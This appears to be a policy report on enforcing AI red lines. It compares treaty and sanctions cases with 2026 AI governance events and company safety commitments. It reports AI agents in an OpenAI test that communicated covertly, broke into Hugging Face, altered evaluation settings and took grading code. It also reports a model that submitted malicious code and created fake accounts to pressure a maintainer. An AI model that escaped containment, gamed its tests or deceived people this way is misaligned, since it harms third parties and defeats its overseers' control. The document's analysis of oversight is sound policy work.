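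A week after that report, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Eleven of the 15 members had voted for it. The snapback's designers had protected the sanctions from a veto but left the appointment of monitors to ordinary procedures, under which Russia and China could still veto it.

The sanctions have not restored Iran's compliance either. UN inspectors still can't verify what happened to about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the war that began in February 2026 makes it impossible to isolate the sanctions' effect. The deal had also stopped meeting the trust condition long before. It set a strong penalty for an Iranian breach but nothing comparable for an American withdrawal, so Iran had much less reason to keep its promises once the United States left.

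### The EU's deficit limit

EU governments agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits within 3 percent of GDP. When a country exceeded the limit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could propose a series of measures that ended in fines for countries using the euro. But the national finance ministers had to approve each step by a qualified majority, a large majority in which bigger countries carry more weight. Each minister knew that his own country might later face the same vote.

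In November 2003, the Commission wanted to step up its procedures against France and Germany. The ministers refused and suspended action against both. They knew both countries were over the limit, and they had a written plan and the authority to act. But confronting two of the EU's largest members would have been unpleasant, while letting them off did the other ministers very little harm.

The EU changed the voting rule in 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis. According to a European Parliament summary, a proposed sanction now counts as adopted unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it. If a qualified majority takes 70 percent of the votes, for example, opponents used to need just over 30 percent to block a sanction and now need 70 percent. As with the snapback, the penalty now goes ahead if the vote is deadlocked.

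The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an EU advisory body, keeps a database of compliance with EU fiscal rules. The European Commission's *Compliance Tracker* counts a country as meeting the deficit rule if its deficit is no more than 3 percent of GDP, or exceeds that by at most half a percentage point for a single year. From 1998 to 2021, member states' average compliance with this rule and three related ones was slightly above 50 percent. It was 67 percent for countries with low debts and 33 percent for those with very high debts. France, which the ministers had spared in 2003, was among the worst performers.

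| Period | What the database shows |
|---|---|
| 2007, before the financial crisis | More than 80 percent of members met the deficit and debt rules, but far fewer met the rules on underlying budgets and spending |
| First ten years of the rules | Large shortfalls on the deficit, underlying budgets and spending |
| 2013 to 2016, after the voting reform | Considerably smaller shortfalls |
| 2011 to 2019 | Shortfalls on underlying budgets and spending moved toward 0.5 percent of GDP, the most that the new rules tolerated |

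The improvement is hard to attribute to the new voting rule. From 2013 to 2016, most member states were in a correction procedure or a rescue programme. Bond markets had also pressed governments hard during the crisis, and the economy later recovered. But the drift toward the tolerated margin suggests that governments treated the leeway as part of their budget. Developers could do the same with a capability threshold if they knew exactly how far past it they could go without consequences.

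The new rule also did not lead to the expected fines. Holler and Reiss (2011) doubted from the start that significant penalties would follow. A later Commission review, summarised by Parltrack, acknowledged that no country had been sanctioned for breaking the reformed rules, so nobody could fully judge whether enforcement had improved. Automatic approval applies only to what the Commission proposes, and in 2016 the Commission recommended cancelling the fines that Spain and Portugal faced. Seikel (2016) argues that reversed voting gave the Commission more discretion over the member states. The reform had made it harder for governments to protect one another, but the Commission still had to be willing to propose fines.

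### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text, according to Milton Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

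Leitenberg adds that the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. Brezhnev had the authority to honour the ban, but he faced no inspectors and could expect little punishment as long as the programme stayed secret.

He may also have doubted that the other side was honouring it. The United States had announced in 1969 that it was giving up its biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the Soviets believed the American programme had continued, and that this belief spurred their own. The United States did give up its weapons, but this did not reassure Moscow, which had no way to verify it.

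One sign of the violation was an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused it, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The United States and Britain protested to Moscow in May 1990, after a senior Soviet scientist had defected and described the programme. When a colonel brought the official denial to a Soviet deputy foreign minister, the minister told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation published by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

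The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reports that Russian officials admitted in 1992 that banned germ weapons work had continued until March of that year, 17 years after the treaty took effect. The admission came after the Soviet Union had collapsed and a new leader had less reason to defend the lie, so it is weak evidence that foreign pressure alone would have worked.

### The Montreal Protocol

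The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. By 2011, its members had cut their total consumption of such chemicals by about 98 percent, mostly ahead of schedule, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). Every country had a strong interest in protecting the ozone layer, but each would have liked others to bear the cost. Several features of the treaty lowered that cost and made free-riding less attractive.

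The Montreal Protocol began modestly. Wealthier countries first agreed to reduce CFCs and freeze their use of halons, the chemicals in some fire extinguishers. In 1990, they agreed on a full phase-out by 2000, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Companies had time to develop substitutes, and a chief executive with a replacement to sell has much less reason to resist a ban. The International Science Council says negotiators could involve producers from the outset because a few of them dominated the market.

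The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. A government that stayed out to attract CFC factories would therefore lose much of the export market that made those factories profitable. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the restrictions lowered the payoff for racing while others held back, and lowered it further as more countries joined.

Poorer countries had done less to cause the problem and could less easily afford to fix it, so they got more time, and a fund paid for by richer countries covered their costs. *The Montreal Protocol* (2005) reports that the fund received about $2 billion between 1991 and 2005. That is an average of roughly $14 million for each of the 142 developing countries counted by the International Science Council. The council says that all 142 had phased out CFCs, halons and other ozone-depleting substances by 2010. UNEP's figure for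 a year later is lower, an 87 percent reduction, because some less damaging chemicals remained in use.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their production and consumption of controlled chemicals every year, and expert panels review the science and available technology before governments update the controls. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* puts these reviews at least every four years. When a country falls behind, a standing committee takes up its case, and Victor found that the committee played a central part in managing such cases in its first six years. This is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommend, since many struggling countries needed money and equipment more than punishment.

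Outsiders can also check whether members comply, because the gases mix into the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that someone had resumed making a banned CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Who judged a crossing | What was meant to follow | What leaders did | Conditions present |
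|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | The American president and his intelligence agencies | Something unspecified, widely understood as force | Called off a strike, then negotiated the removal of declared weapons | Knowledge, authority without a good plan, some price |
| Iran | Any remaining party to the deal | The return of UN sanctions | Waited for years, then restored them just before the deadline | Knowledge, authority and plan, price |
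| EU deficits | The Commission, then finance ministers | Orders to cut deficits, then fines | Suspended action in 2003 and later avoided fines | Knowledge, authority and plan |
| Biological weapons | No inspectors; members could complain | A Security Council investigation | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | Authority |
| Ozone | A committee using members' data | Help for those falling behind, lost trade for outsiders | Phased out nearly all of the chemicals | All four |

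In the Iran and ozone cases, negotiators had specified the response in advance, and the country in breach could not block it. Obama had to improvise an agreement, which turned out better than the strike would have. But it depended on Russia making a useful offer at the right moment, and a plan for stopping a dangerous AI project shouldn't rely on such luck.

The governments that upheld limits also had fairly little to lose by doing so. The European countries that triggered the snapback had kept many of their national sanctions on Iran, so restoring the UN's sanctions changed little for them. The ozone treaty's members had substitutes for the chemicals they were phasing out. By contrast, the EU's finance ministers would have had to confront powerful partners, and Obama would have risked another war by acting.

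The snapback and the EU's voting reform both made punishment the default. The snapback worked as designed because three governments that wanted the sanctions back could start it, while the EU's reform produced no fines because the Commission, which had to start the process, was reluctant. For an AI red line, who can start an automatic process may therefore matter as much as the voting rule. For example, an evaluator could start it by certifying a test result, without asking the government or company that would have to stop.

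Deadlines also helped, since the Europeans acted when they were about to lose their chance. A rule could recreate this pressure by giving a regulator only a few weeks after a worrying test result to halt a model. But a leader who wanted to do nothing could let the time run out, a risk that an automatic halt would avoid.

The sanctions on Iran also show why an agreement needs to protect its inspectors as much as its penalty. Negotiators who design a trigger for AI penalties should settle the inspectors' appointment, budget and access in the same agreement, so that a government that loses the vote can't deny them staff.

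### Limits of the comparison

Five cases are too few to establish which conditions matter most. Four conditions, each present or absent, give 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover only five. The cases are also famous because they went unusually well or badly, and a different selection might support different lessons. For example, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, in 2013, but Syrian forces later used gas again.

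Each outcome also had several causes. The ozone treaty had substitutes, trade restrictions, funding and good data, and any of these could have been decisive. Comparisons within a single case are more useful because fewer other things differ. The Council disregarded the American snapback in 2020 but carried out the European one in 2025 under the same rule, which suggests that a trigger works better when the party using it has kept to the agreement. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after the 1990 meeting that created the fund. This suggests that the fund mattered, although the trade restrictions were also becoming more costly for countries outside the treaty.

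AI moves faster than any of the five earlier subjects. A snapback takes up to 65 days from the first accusation to the return of sanctions. EU ministers were normally supposed to decide on fines within 16 months of the relevant budget reports, and the developing countries took until 2010 to give up CFCs. The chief executive in the earlier example expected a competitor to release a similar model within weeks. Under any of the other three timetables, the model would be in use before the response arrived, and if anyone could download it, no one could recall it.

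In most of these cases, governments were restraining themselves or other governments, but a head of government who enforces an AI red line at home will usually be restraining a private company. The ozone treaty is the closest precedent, because governments used it to restrict products made by a few large firms, but those firms could sell substitutes. An AI company can sometimes do the same, for instance by selling a version of its model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology. But if the red line limits general ability, the company has no substitute to sell, and its rivals will be offering what it can't.

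The most serious difference may be that breaches of AI limits are harder to detect. Governments publish their deficits, sarin leaves traces in victims' blood, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air on the other side of the world. A dangerous AI model can sit inside an ordinary data centre, and the work of building it looks much like legitimate research. The Soviet germ programme was similarly hard to detect. It had thousands of staff, yet Soviet officials were able to deny it for 17 years, and much of what the outside world eventually learned came from people who had worked in it. Proposals for AI verification might make dangerous AI work easier to see.

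## How governments responded to AI dangers in 2026

In 2026, heads of government faced AI models good enough at hacking to worry their security agencies, and then AI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test. Hardly any government had a rule for either danger, so leaders used whatever powers they already had. Their responses are the best evidence so far of how they would treat an AI red line.

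### The June order on testing

Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software, had caused concern in Washington and Brussels since its launch in April, according to PPC Land (2026). PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that President Trump planned to sign an order on such models on 21 May but postponed it because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

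*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, tells the director of the National Security Agency to set a threshold for hacking capability, based on classified tests. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified and give the government access for up to 30 days. In the order, those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, whereas PBS described this as access before public release.

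The order is an if-then commitment that leaves out most of what should follow when its condition is met. It doesn't say what should happen if officials find a model too dangerous to release, and it rules out using the framework to create compulsory licensing. Its threshold also covers only hacking, so a model could be very helpful to someone building a biological weapon without meeting it.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, so it does not cover the most advanced Chinese ones. A lobbyist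 quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool" for those.

Secrecy makes the hacking test harder for developers to game. But it also means that only the government and the developer can know whether a model has crossed the threshold. Because journalists, legislators and foreign governments have never seen the threshold, they can't hold a president to it.

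### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a letter received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without giving details of the security concern. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

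Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's letter contained no evidence to the contrary.

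An official gave Axios a different reason, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back the models, and it wanted them locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. That is a reasonable ground for delay and close to the purpose of a capability limit, but nobody had told the company in advance where the limit was. Transformer also points out that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes it hard to separate worry about safety from a wish to hurt the company.

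The US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users on 27 June after weeks of talks about measures against misuse, MeriTalk reports. The commerce secretary lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. OpenAI had confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to users vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this restriction to pressure from the administration.

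Just Security had argued that a compulsory permit scheme would need authority from an existing or new law, and that courts would quickly block a scheme without it. The administration took its authority from export law, which Congress had not designed for this purpose. Anthropic removed its models on the day it received the letter, a much faster stop than in any of the historical cases.

The method would not have worked on a model that people had already downloaded. It worked here because customers reach these models through servers that Anthropic and its partners control. It also cut off allies. Five days later, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (News Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). The leaders also pledged to coordinate on AI risks, but governments that depend on Washington for access may be reluctant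 to criticise how it uses its power to stop a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed were isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was probably to learn how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

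OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), describes another breach on 19 July. Five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, where they changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot".

Campaigners' published red lines covered the break-in only partly. One example from the Global Call's organisers, listed by CoinGeek, would prohibit the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. But OpenAI had not released the agents involved, and a platform for sharing models may not count as critical infrastructure. The IDAIS scientists' statement fits better, because it says no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The agents chose their target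 without human direction, though whether the harm was serious enough is debatable.

The law had similar gaps. Trump's June order tells prosecutors to give priority to cases against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer illegally, but the main federal hacking statute applies to people who break in intentionally, and OpenAI's staff had apparently not intended the attack. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and this incident caused neither. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if they do so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents met those conditions.

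A much simpler rule, that an AI system must not enter other people's computers without their permission, would have covered what these agents did. Enforcing it would not require anyone to estimate damage or prove intent. The rule would also apply during testing. The June order's framework deals with models that are about to be released, but these agents did their damage before anyone had to decide on a release.

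### Strong responses to weak evidence

In another incident in Britain that month, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer during a test run by the government's AI Security Institute. The institute had left the model connected to the internet with its hacking safeguards off. In October, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which said that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

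Governments responded most forcefully to the incident with the weakest evidence of danger. After a disputed jailbreak, a US government order led to all users losing access to two models, one of them for 19 days. The government isn't known to have issued a comparable order to OpenAI after hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked another company, and the British incident led mainly to research.

The two companies were treated differently partly for practical reasons. Fable 5 was already on sale, so officials had a specific product to withdraw, and a jailbreak remains a danger as long as the model is available. The break-in, by contrast, was over by the time outsiders learned of it, and nobody had decided what penalty or safeguard would be appropriate. The dispute with Anthropic may also explain some of the difference. An agreed list of responses, scaled to how seriously a red line had been crossed,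 would have made it harder to treat the two companies so differently.

### The United Nations in September

Warnings from inside AI companies helped bring presidents and prime ministers into the debate. In mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told a Norwegian news agency that his government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He had been contacting colleagues abroad, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

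On 21 September, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed it, though many reports mention 22 countries. The numbers differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission, as the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) explains in Finnish. The countries included Germany, Canada, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

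The signatories asked for three things:

- Companies should adopt open safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

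It is odd that heads of government appealed to companies, since only a government can make testing mandatory. The proposed institution would be more useful, since it would alert leaders when a red line is crossed and might let them check on one another. But it would only call a meeting, and the text includes neither a threshold nor steps for states to take once they have met.

The UN had been building up to this debate since the summer. In June, its scientific panel on AI warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm", according to the United Nations. A July meeting in Geneva was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, companies and researchers, Brookings notes. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, the panel said existing safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face break-in.

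The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres used his farewell address to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI. He has no power to make a company or country slow down. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted governments to be able to audit models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times, though he also said France would take part in the race to build models. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained of "a race with no ethical boundaries". Trump rejected global control outright and said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in".

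On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke to the Security Council. One of them ran the company that had been attacked, and another ran the company whose agents had attacked it. According to Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the three men asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. These measures would help governments find out when a red line had been crossed. Aguirre wanted countries to go much further, with compulsory licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself.

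On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), they promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publication of results in a standard format. They also accept oversight by national authorities and independent third-party evaluation. Common tests would make it easier to tell whether two rivals had crossed the same red line, but most American and all Chinese frontier developers were missing from the initial list of signatories.

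### Trump, Xi and China's statements

The presidents of the United States and China can stop most frontier projects, while the Paris signatories and the countries behind the September appeal cannot. By mid-September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title adds that they shouldn't be counted out either.

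There is little sign so far of a bargain between the United States and China. The main measures each government announced that autumn were domestic. Trump and several companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Neither measure, as reported, depends on what the other country does. The clearest limit the two governments have endorsed together is still the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons.

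Official Chinese warnings about the danger have become stronger, however. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

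The party risks little by publishing an essay, and Beijing might want to slow an American lead regardless of what it thinks of the danger. But *Qiushi* is written mainly for officials at home, so the essay is better evidence of concern than a speech to foreign diplomats would be. It gives American officials who assume that China's leaders dismiss the danger some reason to reconsider. In an assurance game, reconsidering would make restraint more attractive to them.

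### California sues and Brussels investigates

Most of the legal consequences of the July break-in came in the autumn or later. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the court agrees, other developers will have to plan for liability if careless testing leads to a break-in. That would give chief executives a reason to spend more on isolating their agents even without a new red line, though a judgment could be years away.

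The European Commission has more direct powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before then, it had to negotiate, and PPC Land reports that it reached an agreement with Anthropic on 1 June for access to Mythos, about eight weeks after the model launched.

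By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report from 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Each company had disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for selling a dangerous model but not for losing control of one in the laboratory.

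### What American legislators have proposed

Three bills before Congress would give the federal government clearer powers than export law does. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | What it would let or oblige the government to do |
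|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Place evaluators inside companies and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act differs from the others in what happens when officials do nothing. If the law requires approval, a model stays unreleased until officials approve it, much as sanctions on Iran returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. If officials only have the power to block a release, someone has to decide to use it, probably against a popular company with competitors close behind. But an approval system may put officials under such pressure to clear a backlog that they approve nearly everything.

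The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three, since only it would let the government require pacing. It would also place government staff where they could see a dangerous capability before a model was finished. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

State laws give less power to stop a model. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers. Both laws help a governor learn of a danger, but neither lets her order a developer to halt a project.

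### Powers, use and delay

| Leader or authority | Main power | What they did in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| American president | Export controls | Forced two models off the market, then let them back | Same day to withdraw, 19 days to restore fully |
| American president | Voluntary testing | Signed an order, then kept the resulting framework secret | About two months to design |
| European Commission | Market restrictions and fines, from August | Questioned two companies and planned investigations | About five months from the break-in to the planned investigations |
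| State of California | Lawsuits and penalties | Sued OpenAI | About four months from the break-in |
| Leaders behind the September appeal | Laws in their own markets | Asked for testing and a new institution | About two months from the break-in |
| China's president | Wide authority over Chinese developers | Government promised faster legislation | No date set for a law |
| UN secretary-general | Persuasion | Called for pacing and a global framework | A year proposed for the framework |

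The American president was the only one of these leaders known to have stopped a frontier model, and he needed neither a treaty nor a new law. Officials in Washington can therefore less easily claim that they lack authority than they could before June. The president still has no public rule for when to use that power, and a company that fears he will use it arbitrarily has a reason to tell the government less about its test results.

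Most other leaders have the most influence through access to their markets. The 20 countries in the September appeal could agree not to admit any model that fails a shared test. As with the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the effect would grow as more countries joined. The leaders would have to go without some of the best models, which would probably be difficult for them given the G7's interest in access to American models.

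### The administration's case and the case for binding law

The Trump administration says that the United States leads in AI because it has talent and the government refuses to burden companies with regulation. The June order accepts that advanced AI creates security problems but says officials should work with companies to solve them so that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly". The government can use the strongest models to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. In a statement quoted by King & Spalding, the White House said that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Trump told the UN that the United States would watch AI closely while keeping its lead.

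Voluntary arrangements do have the advantage of speed. Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, while most of the SAFE AI Act would need 18 months. Companies also cooperated with testing before anyone forced them to. Anthropic says the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

But agreeing to a test is much easier than agreeing to a delay. According to the official, the administration asked Anthropic to wait, and Anthropic released the models anyway. OpenAI did limit GPT-5.6 when the government asked, but this was two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused. One refusal and one concession under threat are weak evidence that voluntary restraint works once a model is ready for sale.

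Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that international lawyers should urgently work to regulate the AI industry because the people running it say it is dangerous. Harold Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama, so he knows how reluctant governments can be to accept such regulation.

The theory of restraint gives one reason to favour a treaty. A purely national rule does little to reassure a leader who expects a foreign rival to race, whereas a treaty with verification could. But the Soviet germ weapons programme shows that a binding treaty can fail completely without inspectors, and no treaty will bind the United States while its president rejects the idea. For now, national laws with the same thresholds and tests seem more achievable. They would reduce the risk of one country's companies moving ahead of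 another's, and diplomats could turn them into a treaty later.

### Whether leaders need a crisis before they act

Many people expect leaders to impose real limits on AI only after a disaster. Politicians win no votes for preventing an accident, and the losses from halting a project are obvious. A disaster changes the public mood and the arguments politicians can make. The July break-in gives this view some support. The September appeal refers to AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and the California suit and the planned European investigations both followed incidents of this kind.

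Yet the strongest action of the year came before any known attack by AI models. Trump's June order and the export controls responded to what models might do, and the Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 without claiming in its letter that anyone had been hurt. Støre told reporters in September that he was concerned because of what people inside the companies were saying. A credible warning can therefore be enough to make a leader act, at least when the leader can act quickly and has some other reason to do so.

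The break-in led to speeches, questions and a lawsuit, but it didn't produce a red line either. The institution that the September signatories proposed is still only an idea to explore. Defenders of the crisis argument can reply that the break-in was too small, since nobody died and most voters were unaffected. They may be right, and one year without a lethal accident can't settle the question. But RAND's simulated pandemic suggested that even a large disaster may not lead to the measure that would prevent the next one.

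A crisis seems to speed up leaders' use of existing powers more than it gives them new ones. The European Commission could threaten fines in the autumn because legislators had created that power in 2024 and set its start date. Congress had passed nothing similar, so its members were still drafting bills in December. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of the measures would start around July 2028, and a president who faced a crisis before then would probably have to use export controls again.

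## What AI companies promised and what they then did

Until Congress creates a clear power to stop a dangerous model, American red lines depend largely on AI companies' promises. The companies have been making promises to governments since 2023. On the whole, they have kept promises to test models and add safeguards much better than promises to stop.

### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

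President Biden's administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments.

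Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports.) Poor protection of weights is a serious weakness for red lines, because nobody can halt a model once thieves have a copy.

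All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. A president would need such information to find out that a model had crossed a red line.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they can understate or overstate what companies did. A company may protect its model weights well but not explain how, for fear of helping thieves. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, so a company that scored zero on another may have kept its promise without saying so. The scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection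 of child sexual exploitation. None of the eight commitments involved holding back a finished model, so even a perfect score would not show that a company's chief executive would honour a red line.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual ranking, rates developers on 100 indicators of openness. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that scores fell after some early progress. The scores also depend on what companies choose to publish.

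### The Seoul pledge and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a promise much closer to a red line. Each company agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and publish a plan for staying below them. It would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

All the frontier companies have now adopted the pledge, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), and laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require the frameworks that came out of it. Twelve developers have published such frameworks. The main companies track the same three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. But each company set its own thresholds with little justification, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and only one might report that its model had crossed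 a threshold.

Some frameworks also take account of competitors. OpenAI considers "marginal risk", the danger its model would add to that already posed by other companies' models. This makes sense for a single company, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

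### What companies did when models reached a threshold

The risk of biological weapons was the first real test of these promises. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make such a weapon. It therefore released the model with stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights. OpenAI took similar steps with one of its products two months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers applying such safeguards as a precaution.

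The companies deserve some credit for acting once they could no longer rule out the danger, when a less careful company might have asked for more tests. But the safeguards were ready, so the companies could keep their promise and still release their models. The promise would be harder to keep if the safeguards were not ready.

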